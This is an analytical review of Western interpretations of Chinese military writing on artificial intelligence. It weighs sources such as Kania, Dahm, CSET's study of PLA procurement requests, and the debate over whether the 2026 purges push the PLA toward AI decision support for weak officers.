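| Kania, 2017 | Chinese plans, news, academic and technical papers, talks with PLA academics | Broad survey | The PLA hopes to overtake the United States by changing how wars are fought |
| Dahm, 2020 | *PLA Daily* and other official media | Close reading of selected articles | AI extends the PLA's existing strategy of paralysing enemy systems |
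| CSBA, 2021 | Chinese military theorists | Short summary of shared themes | Theorists see a chance to leap ahead, but parity is possible |
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | Briefings, interviews and published research | Policy inquiry | The United States must adopt AI quickly or lose its lead |
| Pentagon, yearly | Government assessments | Official report to Congress | China expects a revolution in warfare based on AI |
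| Puranen and Kukkola, 2025 | Books, journals, websites and newspapers | Sorting references to AI into themes | Six assumptions make up the Chinese view of future war |

Puranen and Kukkola describe their method most fully. They collected texts dating from January 2014 to October 2024, many of them from CNKI, China's main academic database. They marked the references to AI, grouped them into themes and condensed the themes into six "core assumptions":

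- Autonomous weapons will do more and more of the fighting.
- AI will transform the operational system, and commanders will think together with machines in "hybrid intelligence" (混合智能).
- Small, changeable groups of people and machines will gradually replace big, expensive platforms.
- War will extend into the cognitive domain, with intelligence supremacy as the main prize.
- Economic, cyber and psychological pressure will blur the line between war and peace.
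- AI will change the nature of military power and greatly benefit the armies that master it.

This method is easier to check than a collection of striking quotations because readers know the dates and types of the sources. But Puranen and Kukkola do not count how many texts support each assumption, so readers can't tell whether ten or two hundred authors share it. Condensing a debate into assumptions also hides disagreement. For example, they cite Jia and Wang on the low cost of drones, but Jia and Wang also argued that great powers would still need airfields and aircraft carriers, which fits badly with the third assumption.

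### Who called an AI lead decisive

Puranen and Kukkola come closest to reporting that Chinese writers consider an AI lead decisive. They write that "numerous Chinese scholars", and possibly the PLA's leaders, believe a first-mover advantage would let China challenge American dominance even if only a small share of its forces used AI. They cite one page of the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* for this claim. Later, in comparing China with Russia, they write that scholars in both countries expect AI to offer "a decisive advantage to the so-called first mover".

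The second statement is much stronger than the first, because a country can challenge a dominant rival and still lose to it. One page of a textbook is also weak evidence of what many scholars believe, although it is reasonable evidence of what the NDU teaches its officers.

In the summary of her 2017 report, Kania writes that the PLA is pursuing "leapfrog development" to achieve "a decisive edge" in "strategic front-line" technologies. She gives the Chinese characters for the first and last of these phrases but not for "a decisive edge", which is her own description of the PLA's aim. She was writing about a lead in technology, not predicting that the leader would win a war.

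Kania puts her caveats in the footnotes. In one, she warns that the PLA's leaders did not necessarily share the same views and that the PLA seemed to have no formal strategy for AI. In another, she notes that there was no "coherent, consensus set of ideas" about AI in warfare, although some NDU instructors had begun to teach the subject. In a third, she doubts that PLA writers agreed about taking people out of the loop. Her summary, which the China Aerospace Studies Institute reproduced on its website, includes the claim about a decisive edge but none of these caveats.

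Noon and Bassler thought American and Chinese efforts might end in parity, with neither side gaining "a decisive advantage". They report a Chinese claim that the "crucial edge" will go to the side that better combines human creativity with machine calculation. By that reasoning, an army with slightly worse software but much better staff officers could have the edge.

The National Security Commission on AI warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and that fighting an AI-equipped enemy without having AI would invite disaster. The Chinese government had described a similar danger of China falling behind in its 2019 white paper. The commission was advising Congress on American policy, so its report is better evidence of American fears than of Chinese beliefs.

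The Pentagon's 2025 report is more restrained. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* quotes its statement that China expects the next revolution in military affairs to come "when militaries transition to 'intelligentized' warfare". California Insider introduces the quotation by claiming that the Chinese military "looks to dominate" by integrating AI. The quotation doesn't support that claim, because it is about when war will change for everyone, not who will win.

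The format of the Pentagon's report may have made such misunderstandings more likely. Erickson (2025) points out in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* that the latest edition focuses on new developments and omits general background. Readers who start with it therefore get the conclusion without much of the debate behind it.

Shephard Media's *Deciphering China's AI militarisation* makes a similar change in its account of an Oxford study by the researcher Jeffrey Ding. It opens by referring to a "recent announcement" from Beijing that AI will rewrite the revolution in military affairs, which is a very different kind of evidence from the Chinese academic literature that Ding, quoted in the same article, calls "largely abstract and speculative".

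### Essays treated as doctrine

Analysts who rely on newspapers can easily mistake an essay for doctrine. Dahm warned against this, writing that the Chinese military is "not a hive mind" and that its debates are often contrarian. He called articles in official media "far from authoritative guidance", though he thought publication implied tacit endorsement. In the next paragraph, however, he wrote that "authoritative commentaries" on AI had become more frequent in those same media. His article also opens by saying that the Chinese military as a whole believes it is losing the competition to lead in AI.

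Noon and Bassler generalize further, from the views of some theorists to the plans of the PLA and then to the beliefs of China, without explaining either step. They begin by stating that the PLA has no definition of intelligentization, "let alone a formal plan", and that the theorists' writings are not authoritative. They later write that "the PLA plans to employ all available tools" to weaken an enemy's will, and in their conclusion they write that China "believes it is racing toward AI-enabled future military dominance".

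The best defence of these analysts is that they have few alternatives to unofficial texts. According to CSET, the PLA has published no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and keeps its definitions purposely vague, while Chinese strategists and academics have published thousands of commentaries, reports and articles. Without these, analysts would have little to read except short phrases from Xi.

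Dahm also gives a historical reason to take the essays seriously. The Chinese government wrote in its 2002 white paper that the form of war was developing towards informatization. PLA writers then argued at length about what this meant, and their debate became the basis of informatized warfare theory and doctrine. Dahm thought the 2019 white paper had started a similar debate about AI, which would make some of the essays early drafts of doctrine.

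The precedent supports reading the essays for their common themes more than for any single proposal. In 2003, a careful reader could have predicted that control of information would become central to PLA doctrine, but not which author's proposals the PLA would adopt. In the essays on intelligentized warfare, those themes are faster decisions, unmanned weapons and attacks on the enemy's system. Chen Hanghui's forecast of a singularity is one author's view, and Kania later wrote that she did not consider Chen's article official or entirely authoritative.

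Essays may also be bids for money. Kania thought that the PLA's services might use intelligentization to compete for resources, and that technical and operational officers might differ in their enthusiasm for AI. A naval officer who writes that underwater drones will transform war may believe it, but may also want a larger budget for the navy. Analysts seldom know enough about an author's job to account for this motive.

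### The boldest lines

Analysts and editors like striking quotations. Noon and Bassler quote the *Star Wars* prediction and another author's forecast that fantasies from "mythological fiction" will come true in their first paragraph, though neither describes how an army would fight.

Reading more essays doesn't solve this problem if the analyst then quotes the boldest. Suppose 2 per cent of Chinese essays claim that better AI guarantees victory. An analyst who reads 20 essays chosen at random has a one in three chance of finding at least one such claim, and an analyst who reads 100 has an 87 per cent chance. Finding one shows that the PLA lets people write such things, but doesn't show that many of them do.

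Western analysts cite different passages from the strategist Pang Hongliang, and any one passage alone gives a misleading picture of his views. Takagi's main example of controlling an enemy's will is Pang's idea of tiny robots that threaten politicians in their homes. Puranen and Kukkola instead cite his prediction that autonomous weapons would make it cheaper to go to war, so great powers would attack weaker countries more often. But Pang also expected robot forces to make escalation easier to manage, so that great powers could fight limited wars at sea or in deserts, far from cities.

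Bold claims are worth reporting even when they are rare, because military planners have to consider unlikely dangers and an exaggerated belief can itself cause a war. Takagi's question of whether the PLA overestimates AI is worth asking only because some PLA writers make large claims. Kania also reported both "perhaps irrational enthusiasm" about AI in the PLA and the warnings of more cautious authors.

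Analysts can avoid overstating a claim's importance by reporting how common it is. The CNA survey separated majority from minority views in a fixed set of articles, and Lim counted phrases across a whole newspaper. Lee's *Overtaking on the Curve?* found that most Chinese analysts, and many foreign ones, thought the PLA was still far from revolutionary uses of AI, which describes the literature better than references to *Star Wars* do.

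### American ideas in Chinese texts

PLA writers have studied the American military so closely that a foreign analyst may mistake American ideas in their texts for a Chinese plan. According to Dahm, they borrowed the OODA loop and also adapted the American concept of parallel warfare for their own "parallel operations". Kania found the American distinction between humans in the loop and humans on the loop in PLA theory and in a Chinese patent for controlling several drones. She thought PLA writers had adapted such terms mainly from American texts without always defining them.

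"Algorithmic warfare" is another example. Noon and Bassler noticed that Chinese theorists used the phrase in a similar way to Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary. In 2017 Work had set up a Pentagon team with the phrase in its name to analyze drone video with AI. He was also a leading advocate of the Third Offset, which PLA writers studied. He later became vice chair of the National Security Commission on AI, which warned about China's progress.

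Puranen, in *Informaatiosodasta älysotaan* ("From information war to intelligent war"), calls this exchange a "strategic dialogue". It began with Soviet theorists, who saw new American sensors and precision weapons as the start of a military-technical revolution. Pentagon analysts studied the Soviet theory in the 1980s, and many Americans adopted it after the Gulf War of 1991. China then built its own network of sensors and missiles. By the 2010s, US concern about that network had helped prompt the Third Offset, and China responded with its own plans for AI.

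An essay published by the Hoover Institution argues that each country's perceptions of the other have been a key influence on its AI programme.

Analysts can also make Chinese and American ideas seem more alike than they are. Dahm compared the Chinese idea of "ubiquitous networks" (泛在网络) with Mosaic Warfare, a DARPA concept in which commanders quickly combine many small units in different ways. He also wrote that a Chinese concept of long-range autonomous attack "presumably" borrowed from the US Army. Such comparisons help American readers, but similarity does not prove borrowing, because two armies with the same sensors and missiles may reach the same conclusion independently.

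The criticism that the Chinese texts are borrowed is right about much of the vocabulary but weaker on how the PLA would use the technology. Dahm thought Americans tended to use AI to make attacks more lethal, while PLA strategists wanted it mainly to paralyse an enemy's information systems. He also described a Chinese idea that commanders can build control into a plan before the fighting starts, so that units cut off from headquarters still know what to do. Puranen and Kukkola found Chinese writers more willing than Russian ones to imagine people and machines thinking as a single system.

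Both American and Chinese writers have quoted Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world. Puranen and Kukkola mention the scholar Julian Nocetti's argument that Putin was responding to China's AI plan of July 2017. Two months after Putin spoke, Scharre quoted the remark in the preface to Kania's report. Dahm later found Chinese military authors quoting it in articles such as "The Quiet Rise of an Artificial Intelligence Arms Race".

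Those Chinese authors also cited early findings of the National Security Commission on AI as evidence that the United States wanted to dominate the field. All the military scholars Dahm cited thought China was well behind in military AI, while American officials worried that China would catch up. More recently, DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025) reported the Pentagon's view that Beijing had been catching up in generative AI. Each side can use the other's warnings to argue for more money and has little reason to say it is comfortably ahead.

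Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, describe a marked increase in PLA commentary on AI in war, which they think the 2026 American campaign in Iran encouraged. Several of the articles linked AI to a faster OODA loop. Some also warned of a "Tacitus trap", in which a commander who has seen a system fail repeatedly may reject even its good advice. The Chinese phrase originally describes a government that has lost public trust and is disbelieved even when it tells the truth.

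On 11 March 2026 a reporter asked China's defence ministry about the Pentagon's disputes with American technology companies over military access to AI, and about reports that American forces had used AI in operations related to Venezuela and Iran. The ministry warned against relying on AI for decisions to kill and called for human control. Morris and colleagues call this criticism hypocritical, since the PLA is developing similar systems. The charge is only partly fair, because the PLA articles they describe also insist on human control, and a government can want both more military AI and limits on its use.

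The American operations against Iran and Venezuela are weak evidence that AI decides wars. The United States had far better aircraft, intelligence and combat experience than either country, and would have had these advantages without AI. PLA writers who study the campaigns are more likely to learn how a strong military fits AI into its existing forces than how much AI would help against an equally strong opponent.

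### What the PLA has tried to buy

Military writers can predict anything with few consequences. Political scientists call this problem "cheap talk", and CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* refers readers to a debate about it. Purchases are usually better evidence of intentions because they require funding.

For CSET, Emelia Probasco, Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul examined more than 9,000 requests for proposals related to AI that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In each, a PLA organisation described what it wanted and invited companies to bid. The researchers found the requests with keywords and a language model, used the model to translate them, and read a large subset themselves. They checked the Chinese originals of the requests they analysed.

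Many requests match what the theorists had written:

| Idea in the literature | What the PLA requested | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Faster decisions | Software that automatically combines intelligence from several sources by target location | Closely |
| Prediction of events | Programs that use news and social media to forecast unrest and political tension | Closely, but for whole countries more than for battles |
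| Swarms | A system to control more than 80 aircraft or other airborne machines at over 200 miles | Partly, since control from one place is not self-organisation |
| Attacks on perception | Deepfakes and tools for analysing audiences | Closely for propaganda |

Two hundred miles is about 320 kilometres, more than twice the width of the Taiwan Strait at its narrowest, so the request looks more useful for an operation around Taiwan than for the very short-range drone fighting in Ukraine.

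The requests are also more specific about whom the PLA expects to fight than most essays are. CSET found many requests for technology to detect American ships and submarines, and others for ways to counter American space systems. This resembles the PLA's long-standing search for weaknesses in American forces more than the hope of inventing an entirely new kind of war.

CSET's sample is limited to public documents, many of which the PLA wrote to attract companies that had not worked with it before. The researchers found no requests for major weapons and left most drones and robots for later studies, so the sample provides little evidence of how many swarms the PLA will buy. They did not count requests by task, because many were vague or covered several tasks. CSET's interpretation is difficult to check because the documents are no longer online and CSET withheld references to individual requests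 due to their sensitivity.

A request also doesn't show that the PLA received anything. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul continued their argument in *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a CSET article for *Foreign Affairs*. CSET has also studied 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts published in the same two years. An award is stronger evidence than a request because the buyer has chosen a supplier. Earlier CSET research found that China's suppliers of military AI had become more diverse, which suggests that Xi's policy of drawing on civilian companies has had some effect.

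Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests would not show what share of its requests the PLA filled. Some awards probably answered requests from before 2023, some requests from late 2024 led to contracts later, and the PLA may not publish every award. Even a completed contract might produce a prototype that no unit uses. Nouwens concludes that outsiders can't accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces.

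The PLA is spending money on many of the functions its theorists describe, which suggests that the literature is more than talk. But its contracts are small and experimental, as one would expect from an army that is still finding out what AI can do. An army convinced that an early lead would decide the next war would probably spend much more, though it might do so in secret.

### The purge and the case for replacing weak officers

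On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced that it was investigating Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the CMC, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. According to Lim, they were the last two men at the top of the Chinese military with substantial operational experience. Their removal left only one of the six members Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022.

The losses went well beyond the commission. Lim wrote in August that full generals led only two of the five theatre commands, the Eastern and the Central. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key posts had permanent holders and nearly half had interim ones. Erickson notes that the Pentagon's 2025 report had already made public some removals of generals and admirals.

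Weapons designers also disappeared from academy listings. Morris and colleagues report that in March 2026 the Chinese Academy of Engineering removed three specialists in radar, nuclear engineering and missile guidance from its roster. The profile of Yang Wei, chief designer of the J-20 stealth fighter, vanished from another academy's website. To build intelligent weapons, the PLA needs such people at least as much as it needs generals.

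Xi's reasons for removing Zhang and Liu are uncertain. Some analysts think the two men had told him that the PLA could not learn to conduct joint operations as quickly as he wanted. Analysts also disagree about the effects. According to Lim, Joel Wuthnow thinks the disruption is temporary and the greater danger will come in the late 2020s, when new commanders may be less willing to contradict Xi. Rob Pierce expects frightened officers to script their exercises and exaggerate their readiness. Christopher Nye thinks the purges have destroyed the informal networks through which honest information reached the top.

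According to Lim's summary of their *Foreign Affairs* article, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul argue that China's leaders do not fully trust the PLA's chain of command and may use AI to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Their CSET report makes a similar claim about decision-support software. As early as 2017, Kania suggested that AI might appeal to the PLA as a way around its personnel and bureaucratic problems, though she also thought those problems could hinder the PLA's use of AI. In 2025 Nouwens wrote that leaders who worried about corruption might turn to AI-enabled command to overcome disloyalty.

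A request for "decision support" could describe a system meant to address either inexperience or disloyalty among officers. A loyal but inexperienced battalion commander needs an assistant that strengthens him by pointing out missing information and suggesting plans. A leader who fears disloyal generals needs a system that reduces their power by letting headquarters watch units directly and send them orders without going through the generals.

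Lim objects that there is "almost no support" in *PLA Daily* for replacing commanders with AI. Lim concludes that if AI is replacing weak commanders, the leadership is imposing this on an institution that has publicly committed itself to the opposite.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because Bresnick and colleagues write of AI compensating for weak officers, while Lim mostly tests whether AI should take over their authority. An inexperienced commander could follow a machine's suggestions nearly every time and still sign every order, and *PLA Daily* could truthfully write that the commander decides. Lim's evidence is strong against AI openly replacing commanders, but it has much less bearing on whether they would quietly come to depend on it.

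The newspaper's silence is also hard to interpret. PLA publications have criticised weak officers for years, notably with the slogan of the "five incapables" (五个不会), which describes commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. So incompetence is not a forbidden subject. But the newspaper would almost certainly never publish an article saying that Xi distrusts his generals and wants to replace them with software, whether or not it was true.

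The purchases don't prove that the PLA is trying to make up for inexperienced officers. It would want software to combine intelligence and compare plans even if its officers were excellent, because sensors now produce more data than people can read. CSET compares these systems with America's Maven, Israel's Lavender and Gospel, and Ukraine's Delta, and nobody concludes from Delta that Ukraine's officers lack experience. The PLA published the purchase requests in 2023 and 2024, after earlier purges had begun but before Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli were removed, so the removal of these two men cannot explain the requests.

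Bresnick and colleagues are convincing about what the PLA wants to build, but their explanation of why is more speculative. Lim's better objection is that planning software would rely on reports from the same officers whose weaknesses it is supposed to make up for. If Xi has more reason to distrust those reports, the system can do less to help him.

Analysts can also judge PLA officers through the accounts of foreign personnel who have encountered them. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman 2026) draws on such accounts from naval, air and army personnel of countries including the United States, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan. The title is the PLA's own term for the complacency of an army that has not fought for decades. A pilot who has flown near Chinese fighters can judge how well their crews handle a surprise, which newspapers and contracts do not reveal, but cannot tell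 whether the general who sent them trusted a staff officer or a machine.
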